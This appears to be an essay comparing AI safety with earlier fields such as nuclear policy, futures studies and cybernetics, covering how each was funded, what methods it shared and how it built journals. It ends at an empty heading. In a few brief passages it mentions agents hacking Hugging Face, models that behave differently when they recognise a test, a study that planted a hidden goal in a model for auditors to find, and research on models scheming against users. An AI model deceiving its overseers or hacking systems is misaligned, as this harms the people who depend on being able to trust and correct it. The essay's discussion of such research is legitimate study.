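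MacArthur hired evaluators to study its departure from the nuclear field, and they interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. The resulting report, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), covers ten core organisations that shared $12.8 million of the final grants. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still doubted they could go on as before. The exit also undid some of what the final grants had paid for. The foundation had spent another $5.5 million partly on bringing new kinds of people into the field, and a few of those grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

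This falls well short of the collapse that Toma feared, but the interviews stopped within months of the last grants, and the evaluators did not count jobs. Inside Philanthropy, a news site about foundations, also spoke to grantees in 2024, when MacArthur was closing several large programmes. It reported in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties because its funding base was so small. Professors who study deterrence in political science departments kept their salaries throughout.

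### Small sums that lasted

Luke Muehlhauser later worked for Open Philanthropy, then the largest foundation funding AI safety, and looked for precedents for its work. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) concludes that the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding conferences, fellowships, centres and professorships, often work. In bioethics, the case he studied most closely, he estimates that private and public funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics.

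Bioethicists were lucky in their timing. American doctors were neglecting medical ethics when transplants and research scandals made it urgent, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. By 1984, 84 percent did. By then, schools were paying people to teach the subject, and bioethicists had written the available textbook.

Law and economics, which uses economics to analyse legal rules, grew in a similar way. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and other law schools then wanted their own. Olin and other conservative foundations contributed at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Olin also supported 33 economics students through law school, 16 of whom got academic posts. The professors stayed after the foundation spent the last of its money and closed in 2005, as its founder had wished.

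Donors also kept cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) going for decades, though neither field grew much. Most scientists doubted both fields' claims, and Muehlhauser thinks their advocates made things worse by courting the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging neighbouring sciences. He warns that his impressions of every case except bioethics come from quick reading.

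The sums in this table are in the money of the time, and cover different lengths of time.

| Field | Foundation money | Who mainly pays the researchers now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology | About $25 million in the US, 1932–1959 | Universities and governments |
| Black studies | Almost $31 million from Ford, 1982–2007 | Universities |
| Bioethics | $10–20 million, including some public money, late 1960s to 1970s | Universities and hospitals |
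| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million, 1985–1989 | Law schools |
| Nuclear policy | $460 million from MacArthur, over three decades | Foundations, and universities for some |

The nuclear policy community received the most money and is the least secure of the five fields. The comparison is a little unfair to MacArthur, which wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war and had not set out to create a discipline. But it is hard to find any sign in these cases that more money makes a field last longer. In the other four fields, someone other than the original funder took over paying the salaries.

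### AI safety's patrons

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI safety grants in 2015 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected the year's total to pass $1 billion, which would be more than twice what MacArthur spent on nuclear security in three decades.

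AI safety has already lost one large funder. In February 2022 the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety and other long-term causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of its grants.

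The bankruptcy lawyers also tried to recover some of the money the fund had already paid out, to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, returned $1.25 million, and the lawyers demanded information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same area while it reconsidered which work to support.

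Even so, the number of people working full-time on AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The Future Fund had lasted only nine months, so few organisations had come to rely on it, and Open Philanthropy and the AI companies kept funding the field. MacArthur's grantees had relied on one foundation for decades and had fewer other funders to turn to.

Companies are less reliable funders than their wealth suggests. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, said in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI. Other companies give smaller grants in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety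 Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models.

The field's funders have also become less independent of one another. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to total American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic did so in autumn 2026. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' value.

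Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose some 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One grantmaker he consulted got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor, are heavily invested in AI too. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic. Another of Chen's commenters thought this exposure might not matter much, since safety money would be worth far less if AI had stalled. Researchers could still lose their jobs, however, and the argument assumes that AI is less dangerous when share prices fall. Prices could also fall because AI had become cheap and many companies could make it.

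### The renamed institutes

Government funding depends on elections rather than share prices. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and began with about $10 million.

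In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

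Both institutes survived a change of governing party, unlike Congress's Futures Research Group and Office of Technology Assessment. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, the British institute continued to test models and fund alignment research. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the American centre also continued testing, and in autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

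Politics therefore affected what the institutes studied more than whether they existed. Work on weapons, hacking and foreign rivals kept its support because ministers of any party can defend it, while research on bias lost support in Britain. Researchers should probably not count on these institutes for topics outside national security, and should expect to justify topics within it on security grounds. Two years is also too short to show whether the institutes will last, since the Office of Technology Assessment lasted more than twenty years before Congress closed it.

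Government institutes also compete with richer funders for staff. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, the foundation's largest AI safety grant.

### One large patron or several

A single large funder can act quickly. Coefficient Giving agreed to give the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million twelve days after its first conversation with him. The money is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it. Government research councils usually send proposals to several outside reviewers and take months.

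Large patrons can also be patient, as the Rockefeller Foundation was with Perutz, and they can back ideas that established scholars dismiss. Weaver paid for physics in biology laboratories. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety when few machine learning professors took it seriously, and peer reviewers would probably have rejected much of that work. A small group of funders can also correct its mistakes together. Muehlhauser describes how conservative foundations funded a chain of regional law firms in the 1970s, with poor results. In 1980 a critical report by Michael Horowitz persuaded many of the foundations to invest in universities and long-term intellectual work, which was much more successful.

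A funder's patience depends on the people in charge, however. MacArthur funded the field for over thirty years, then ended its programme earlier than planned after one strategy review. Toma describes another danger, "philanthropic life-support", in which an organisation's only funder keeps it running for years out of habit or because the people involved like one another, but doesn't give it enough to do good work.

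A dominant patron also influences what people study even if it gives no orders, because applicants learn what the funder likes and propose more of it. Muehlhauser notes that the neoliberal economists of the mid-twentieth century had an advantage in raising money because their ideas suited big business and the rich. Some AI safety research similarly suits AI companies. An AI company can make money from a method that makes its model follow instructions more reliably, but not from evidence that it should delay a release. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares may come to prefer the first kind of work without noticing. So far Coefficient Giving has also funded the second kind. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

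Other funders exist, but they are much smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI, offers around $10 million in total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a fund that has given grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects since 2017, and warns that the fund is reorganising and may pay late. Someone whose idea Coefficient Giving rejects can apply to such funds for a first year's salary, but is unlikely to get enough for a laboratory. Companies and universities also provide funding, and only a minority of recent conference papers on AI safety have a confirmed link to known safety funders or organisations.

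The environmental and animal advocacy movements, Muehlhauser's cases of growth through many small donors, are made up more of campaigners than of researchers. Many people will give money to save a forest, but few will give every month to fund a study of how language models represent facts. A research field that wants independence from its main patron is more likely to get it from universities, or from a second large funder whose money comes from a different source, than from small donors.

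Coefficient Giving's recent grants fund larger budgets and new organisations, and the two renewals it describes in detail last two and three years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. The foundation thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years and expects other donors to follow, so it wants organisations to be ready to use those donors' money. The $160 million for Resolution could have endowed 32 professorships at $5 million each. A university can take a year or more to fill a chair, and the new professor's first doctoral students need about five more years to finish, so most of the benefit would come in the 2030s and later.

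## A method the field can call its own

To fill an endowed chair, a university needs people who can tell which candidates do good work. A field has a methodological identity when its members share techniques and standards for making that judgement. For example, economists who disagree about the minimum wage can usually agree on whether a study of it used a sound comparison group.

Sharing a subject or a cause does not enable a field's members to judge one another's work. Historians, psychiatrists and epidemiologists all study suicide, but few historians could say whether a psychiatrist's drug trial was well run. Chemists, nurses and fundraisers all fight malaria, but most of them can't assess each other's work either.

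Strategic management got its standards by borrowing methods from economics. Futures studies tried to develop methods of its own, and the best known is Delphi.

### How Delphi works

RAND researchers developed Delphi in the late 1940s and 1950s to get usable answers from experts on questions that data couldn't settle. Peter OBrien's *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (1978) summarises the reasoning of two of them, Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher. They argued that experts in the "inexact sciences" know a great deal that they can't fully put into words, and that a good procedure could draw on this knowledge.

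*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features of the procedure. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, so that nobody defers to the most senior or most talkative person. They answer it more than once and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The final answer is a statistic, usually the median, rather than a text that everyone has agreed to sign.

Suppose a transport planner asks seven engineers in what year half of the new lorries sold in their country will drive themselves.

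| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2045 | 2060 | 2090 | 2038 |
| 2 | 2033 | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 | 2042 | 2050 | 2070 | 2038 |

After the first round the planner works out the median, 2038, and the quartiles, 2032 and 2060, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The answers from engineers A and G fall outside the quartiles, so the planner asks them for their reasons. A writes that motorway driving needs little new technology. G writes that insurers will refuse to cover the lorries. The planner sends everyone the median, the quartiles and both reasons, without names, and asks for new answers. In the second round the gap between the quartiles shrinks from 28 years to 16. The planner repeats this until the answers stop changing and reports 2038.

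The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's guesses. If the true year is later than the median of 2038, everyone who guessed earlier than 2038 is further off than the median, and the reverse holds if the true year is earlier. So a planner who can't tell which engineer knows best has at least an even chance of doing as well with the median as with an engineer picked at random.

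In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues also tested the feedback, by asking students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 questions that an almanac could answer. The students worked in fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people. The experimenters knew the answers, and the students mostly had to estimate. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

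### Sackman's critique

The sharpest criticism of Delphi also came from RAND. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) compared about 150 Delphi studies with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He found that the studies ignored nearly all of the standards.

His most serious complaint was that hardly anyone had checked Delphi forecasts against what later happened. Dalkey's almanac questions did not persuade him, because estimating a known fact from the past is very different from forecasting a complicated event decades away. Researchers who did try to check old forecasts sometimes asked another panel for its opinion on whether the events had happened.

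Sackman also thought the shrinking spread of answers was mostly conformity. He compared it to an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light. The light seems to move, because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who made their estimates alone gave very different figures for the movement, but when they heard one another's figures they soon settled on a common one, although the light had not moved. Engineer G, in the example above, may have moved from 2090 to 2070 because of A's argument, or only because 2090 looked foolish beside a median of 2038, and the table would look the same in either case.

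He also doubted that panellists thought hard. While he was writing, he took part in a Delphi study by Bell Canada and timed himself. He answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or one every 19 seconds.

Sponsors could also choose the panel to suit themselves. Sackman describes a consulting firm that used Delphi to advise the US government on safe levels of asbestos exposure for workers. Only one member of the health panel had no financial tie to the asbestos industry. That member asked why anyone was guessing, since researchers had already measured how many asbestos workers died.

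Sackman wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconceptions, though he conceded that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a 1975 issue to responses. Joseph Coates, an American futurist, argued that Sackman had missed Delphi's purpose, which was to help people deliberate about questions that had no scientific answer.

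Coates's defence is reasonable, but it involves a large concession. If a Delphi panel is a way of organising a discussion, there is no special reason to think its median is right, and the median is what most people who commission a study want.

Later evidence is more favorable to Delphi than Sackman was. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simply pooling first answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. These results are hard to explain if the feedback produces only conformity. But *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there were still few such studies and that many did not report the conditions under which researchers ran them.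 The studies also had to use questions whose answers would be known within a reasonable time, so Sackman's objection about long-range forecasts still stands.

The use of experts has less support. OBrien reviewed comparisons of expert and lay panels and found little difference between them, with one exception. In one of these studies, 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts of home communication services. If that result is general, clients have little reason to pay experts for forecasts.

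The procedure for running Delphi panels is easy to copy, and professions outside futures studies copied it. O'Brien's own subject was educational planning, where Delphi was already popular in the 1970s. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), medicine is now the most notable user and treats Delphi as a gold standard for gathering expert opinion. A doctor who runs a panel on when to operate doesn't need a futurist's help, and other doctors will review the result.

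### Scenarios and a second standard

The field's other well-known method is the scenario, a description of how the future might unfold. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay from the field's boom years, listed it with Delphi among the more arcane forecasting methods. Muehlhauser (2017) notes that some writers call Herman Kahn a father of the technique.

In one common version, an electricity company lists what it can't predict and picks the two uncertainties that matter most, such as whether demand will grow quickly and whether the government will tax carbon heavily. Combining their possible outcomes gives four futures. Staff write a short history of how each came about, then check every investment against all four. A gas plant might make money in only one of them, while a stronger grid might be worth building in every one.

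Scenarios are meant for events that *Delphi technique* (2007) regards as unknowable, meaning that people can imagine them but not predict them. A scenario that never happens is therefore not a mistake. The company in the example knows that at least three of its four stories will turn out wrong. The exercise succeeds if it led to better decisions, but that is very hard to find out because nobody can see what the company would have done without it.

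In the late 1960s, left-wing futurists went further. They rejected scientific prediction and used its models and forecasts to imagine ways out of the existing system, as Christian Dayé describes in *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society* (2021), a review of Andersson's history of the field. Robert Jungk's future workshops, in which ordinary people worked out what future they wanted, belong to this tradition.

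The field therefore had two standards for good work. A Delphi forecast is good if it comes true, while a future workshop is good if its participants leave with a broader sense of what is possible. Someone trained in one tradition has no obvious way to judge work from the other.

### Decades without an answer

Even futurists who cared only about accuracy had trouble knowing who was good, because it takes about forty independent yes-or-no forecasts to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, someone who is right 70 percent of the time from someone who is right half the time. A weather forecaster makes that many in six weeks. A futurist who makes two thirty-year forecasts a year needs twenty years to make forty and must then wait another thirty to check the last one.

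Economists have been able to check their forecasts much sooner. Sackman cites a study of eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output between 1953 and 1963. The experts were wrong by $10 billion on average. Someone who assumed that output would grow by as much as it had the year before would have been wrong by $12 billion. The result was embarrassing, but economists had it within a few years and could try to do better.

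RAND's 1964 panel had to wait much longer for its forecasts to be checked. Melissa Bauman reviewed them in 2020 in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* The panel had expected the world's population to reach eight billion by 2100, but it did so in 2022. One expert thought that people would breed intelligent apes for menial work. By 2020 most of the panellists were dead or long retired, so the results could not affect anyone's reputation.

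A few futurists have graded their own field's forecasts. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) uses a five-point scale to grade 107 forecasts about the year 2025 that a team had made about fifteen years earlier. Because 2025 was still sixteen years away, one of the grades was "coming soon", which relies on the grader's opinion. In 2002 Richard Albright asked a panel to judge a hundred innovations that Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their book *The Year 2000* (1967). The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, though about 80 percent of those on computers and communications did well.

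Some forecasts can never be checked against what happens. *The Limits to Growth* described what would happen if nothing changed, and if a government acts on such a warning, no one can observe whether it was right.

The most thorough work on forecasting skill came from outside futures studies. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that many of them did no better than simple rules such as assuming no change. Tetlock could score the forecasts because he mostly asked questions that events settled within a few years, while futurists had usually chosen questions for their importance.

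### Cybernetics

Cybernetics had a more rigorous method than futures studies and far more famous founders, but it did not become a discipline in the United States either. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. They knew that a gun that overcorrects its aim swings back and forth past the target. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happened in people, and he told them about patients with damage to part of the brain. When these patients reach for a pencil, their hand overshoots, corrects too far and swings uncontrollably from side to side.

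Norbert Wiener concluded that one theory could cover systems made of nerves and systems made of motors. Both measure the gap between where they are and where they should be and act to reduce it, and this feedback goes wrong in the same ways in each. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) extended the idea to machines, animals and, more cautiously, societies. Mathematicians, neuroscientists, psychiatrists and anthropologists, including John von Neumann and Margaret Mead, discussed the idea at ten conferences held by the Macy Foundation between 1946 and 1953.

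In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), the historian Ronald Kline describes what followed. Enthusiasts disagreed about whether cybernetics was a universal science, a branch of engineering or a source of useful comparisons. Researchers in other fields took the parts they wanted. Control engineers had used feedback before Wiener and went on using it. Communications engineers took up information theory, which Claude Shannon had published in the same year as Wiener's book. John McCarthy, who organised a summer workshop on thinking machines in 1956, called the subject artificial intelligence, partly to keep his distance from Wiener. Jay Forrester, a control engineer at MIT, modelled companies and cities as feedback systems, and his approach led to the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. The main American laboratory for cybernetics, at the University of Illinois, relied heavily on military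 grants and closed in the 1970s after those grants ended.

Part of the trouble was that cybernetics depended on other fields to check its claims. Wiener's theory suggested that faulty feedback might cause a patient's tremor, but someone had to study nerves to find out, and other physiologists would judge whether the study was any good. Cyberneticians had no test of their own for whether a comparison between a gun and an arm was true or merely attractive. Shannon saw the same danger in his own theory, and warned in a short 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", that applying it to a new subject took slow experimental work and was more than a matter of translating words.

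A method that serves every subject can still support a discipline. Statistics is an example, and University College London had a department for it by 1911. Statisticians can prove that a procedure will mislead people no more than one time in twenty, or test it on simulated data where they know the truth, without knowing the medicine or farming that others apply it to. They also had students, since every science degree needs a statistics course. Cybernetics departments appeared in a few places, such as the University of Reading, and the Soviet Union built large institutes under the name, mostly for computing. Where the name lasted, someone had usually attached it to specific engineering work.

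### What AI safety's members share

People disagree even about what AI safety includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software, invasions of privacy and misinformation, as well as work on AI that might escape human control.

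They contrast this with two narrower views. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and many of its organisations and researchers describe it this way. Under the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each is and propose ways to reduce the risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both views leave out work that plainly belongs. Most technical research uses present-day models and applies to small harms as much as to large ones. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, a question no engineering method can settle.

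They also think a narrow field would do less good, because it would ignore experts who could help. An obvious objection is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would get the priority it merits, rather than automatic priority.

The paper's definition is a sensible guide to whom a conference should invite, but its appeal to "merits" is a problem. Someone who studies discrimination in lending and someone who studies whether future models will deceive their makers disagree about which work is best largely because they weigh evidence differently, so telling them to fund the best work doesn't resolve the disagreement. The Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception both define the field by a shared cause. Only the Engineering Conception defines it by a method, and the paper gives good reasons for rejecting that conception.

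Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that members of a mature science share model solutions that teach newcomers what a good problem and a good answer look like. Before a science matures, rival schools argue about the basics. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on the role of social workers, treats the changing names for concern about AI, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, as a sign of this immaturity. This is weak evidence, because the names belong partly to different groups working at the same time, and strategic management changed its name just as it was becoming established.

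The claim fits some parts of the field better than others. Interpretability researchers do have model solutions. In a well-known 2022 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced which parts of a small language model lead it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Newcomers learn the craft by repeating this study. But researchers still disagree about how to evaluate explanations of this kind. A later group found that scores for how well one fits the model varied considerably with small changes in how researchers switched off the other parts.

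### Proving that something won't happen

Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that alignment research needs different standards from other AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, which takes only one good demonstration, but alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when someone provokes it or it has a motive to hide.

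Testing alone cannot easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. In a day, a model that answers a million requests could still fail a thousand times. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without one. Engineers instead rely on backups and on what they know about each part. Nobody yet understands the parts of a large language model well enough to do this. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is wrong if it can recognise a test and behave differently.

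Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and offers early data on current practice from ten alignment papers, which he scored on five points. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

Navaie accepts that ten papers scored by one person can't show much, and he is preparing a larger study. The measure also seems unfair, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Checking whether anyone has replicated two-year-old papers would be more informative.

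### Outsiders' studies of the field

Sociologists and other critics have begun to study AI safety as a culture. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the study of threats to human survival. They find that the community works through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that outsiders need to understand how it combines moral convictions with factual claims before they can evaluate those claims.

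The criticism has some force where evidence is thin. If the people who estimate the chance of catastrophe also recruited one another through a shared worry about it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Sackman thought much the same about agreement on Delphi panels. The criticism matters less where experiments can prove a researcher wrong. Most cancer researchers badly want to cure cancer, for example, but trials still show that some of their drugs don't work.

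Their account also fits the field's older core better than it fits the many recent authors with no known link to its organisations and funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that this core, in building its own intellectual institutions, lost some of academia's strengths along with its burdens.

The programme of the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) shows how far such criticism has spread. Ahmed is a keynote speaker. Some talks are about power, such as one on AI safety as an instrument of "AI hegemony", and a few are about method. Alexandru Mateescu asks how AI safety defines its object of inquiry, and Mariana Lins Costa discusses "methodological anthropomorphism" in safety evaluations, which means treating a model in a test as if it were a person.

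Researchers within the field have raised the same worry. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares studies of whether AI models scheme against their users with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human meaning into them. When one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed videos of his chimpanzee Nim, he saw that Nim was mostly imitating the teachers. Funding for the work soon fell away. The paper recommends control conditions and clearer theories, both familiar standards in psychology.

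### Where experiments answer quickly

AI safety researchers get answers at very different speeds, depending on what they study.

| Work | What can prove it wrong | Usual wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defences against malicious prompts | Someone breaks the defence | Hours to weeks |
| Interpretability | Changing part of a model doesn't have the predicted effect | Hours to weeks |
| Supervising models that know more than the supervisor | Experts check the result on a task that they understand | Weeks to months |
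| Assurance that a released model is safe | Someone notices an incident | Months to years |
| Proposals for laws and treaties | Results in the few countries that try them | Years |
| Estimates of the chance of catastrophe | The catastrophe | Possibly never |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is much easier to assess than work on future ones. Ambitious young researchers presumably notice this, which gives them good reason to choose problems from the top of the table. But machine-learning researchers outside AI safety already have the skills for most of those problems. The questions that set AI safety apart are mostly further down the table, and concern systems that may be more capable than their overseers and may hide what they are doing.

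Some researchers have tried to get faster answers to questions that would otherwise take a long time to settle by setting up cases where someone already knows the truth. In sandwiching, which Sam Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022, experimenters choose a task on which a model knows more than an ordinary person but less than a specialist. Ordinary people try to get correct answers out of the model, and the specialist then marks the answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

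This kind of exercise is the nearest thing AI safety has to a method of its own. It has clear winners and losers, and it takes a mixture of skills that few computer science departments teach. It also has the weakness that Sackman found in Dalkey's experiments. Dalkey knew the answers to his almanac questions, just as the Anthropic researchers knew what goal they had planted. A team that can find a planted goal may not be able to find one that arose by itself during training, depending on how closely the two resemble each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that all work meant for future systems rests on a similar assumption, that lessons from today's models will carry over. Researchers can test this assumption gradually by checking whether methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next. New generations have lately come every few months, so researchers can learn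 much faster than the futurists of 1964 did.

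## Journals and control over reputation

Researchers who share a method can recognise one another's good work, but a dean or a hiring committee from another subject usually can't. In most disciplines, these outsiders learn what the specialists think by looking at where a candidate has published.

### From a reviewer's opinion to a job

When a researcher submits an article to a journal, the editor asks two or three specialists to read it and then decides whether to publish it. A hiring committee with 200 applicants, each with ten articles, would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to spend two hours on every article. It therefore reads a few articles by shortlisted applicants and otherwise relies on the names of the journals.

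Reviewers influence what people study as well as what gets published. A doctoral student who knows that the leading journal rarely accepts interviews as evidence will probably learn statistics instead. This gives a field the reputational control that Whitley described, but only if its own members do the reviewing and hiring committees trust them.

Scholars did not always depend on such verdicts. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, link the history of academic publishing to the growth of universities and note that most scholars before the nineteenth century were wealthy. Someone with a private income did not need to satisfy a hiring committee. Shawrav (2026), in *From interdependent movements to shared action*, counts overreliance on journal prestige among the well-documented problems of research assessment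 today, and argues that reforming publishing won't solve it unless universities also change how they assess people.

Futures studies has had journals since 1968 but has little control over its scholars' reputations. The University of Turku gives weight to articles in the field's leading journals when it hires a futurist, but few other departments have a reason to. A sociologist who applies for tenure with articles in *Futures* has to persuade colleagues who have never read it. Even sympathetic outsiders can find the journal's standing hard to judge. When someone proposed a *Futures* issue on altruism, a commenter on *Futures of altruism special issue* wondered how much academic prestige the journal had with an impact factor of 1.242, which measures how often its articles are cited. International business had a journal ten years before the *Strategic Management Journal* appeared, but most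 international business scholars still need the approval of finance or marketing professors.

Whether other departments count a field's articles in tenure decisions is a better test than whether the field has a journal. AI safety papers often pass this test because many of them appear at machine-learning conferences, which computer science departments respect. AAAI (2026), a large AI society, has a special track on alignment in its conference proceedings. But the reviewers at these conferences are mostly machine-learning researchers, so papers have to meet machine learning's standards to be accepted.

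### The Alignment Forum

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, thought the field could do without a journal. They opened a trial version in July 2018 and the full site that October, replacing a smaller forum from about 2015. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but that the internet allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They expected an online forum to be a better way for the field to develop standards and methods, and to bring in newcomers.

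Researchers used the forum heavily. A 2022 collection of writing on alignment contained 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 full-length papers from the preprint server arXiv, although a post is usually much shorter than a paper. Someone could post a half-formed idea and get several objections within a couple of days. Members also selected which work the forum carried. One user warned that membership depended so much on trust that the forum could look like an old boys' club.

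The founders were right about speed but less right about how thorough the reviewing would be. Jess Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, lead the effort to start an alignment journal. In plans the Alignment Journal published in April 2026, they observe that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, while most get no in-depth expert review. Universities also give experts little credit for commenting on forum posts.

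The argument for founding the forum did not address hiring committees. A journal improves articles and also certifies them to people who can't judge them, but the forum was designed mainly to improve them. Alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits lose little from this, because their employers can judge the posts themselves. A mathematician who wants tenure loses much more, because the rest of the mathematics department won't know how to judge a popular forum post.

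Even so, some forum users opposed a separate journal because they thought it would divide researchers' attention, and they preferred to have links to all relevant work in one place. A supporter of a journal replied that a forum will supply too little careful criticism, because it takes effort and people don't naturally seek criticism from readers who think differently from them.

### The Alignment Journal

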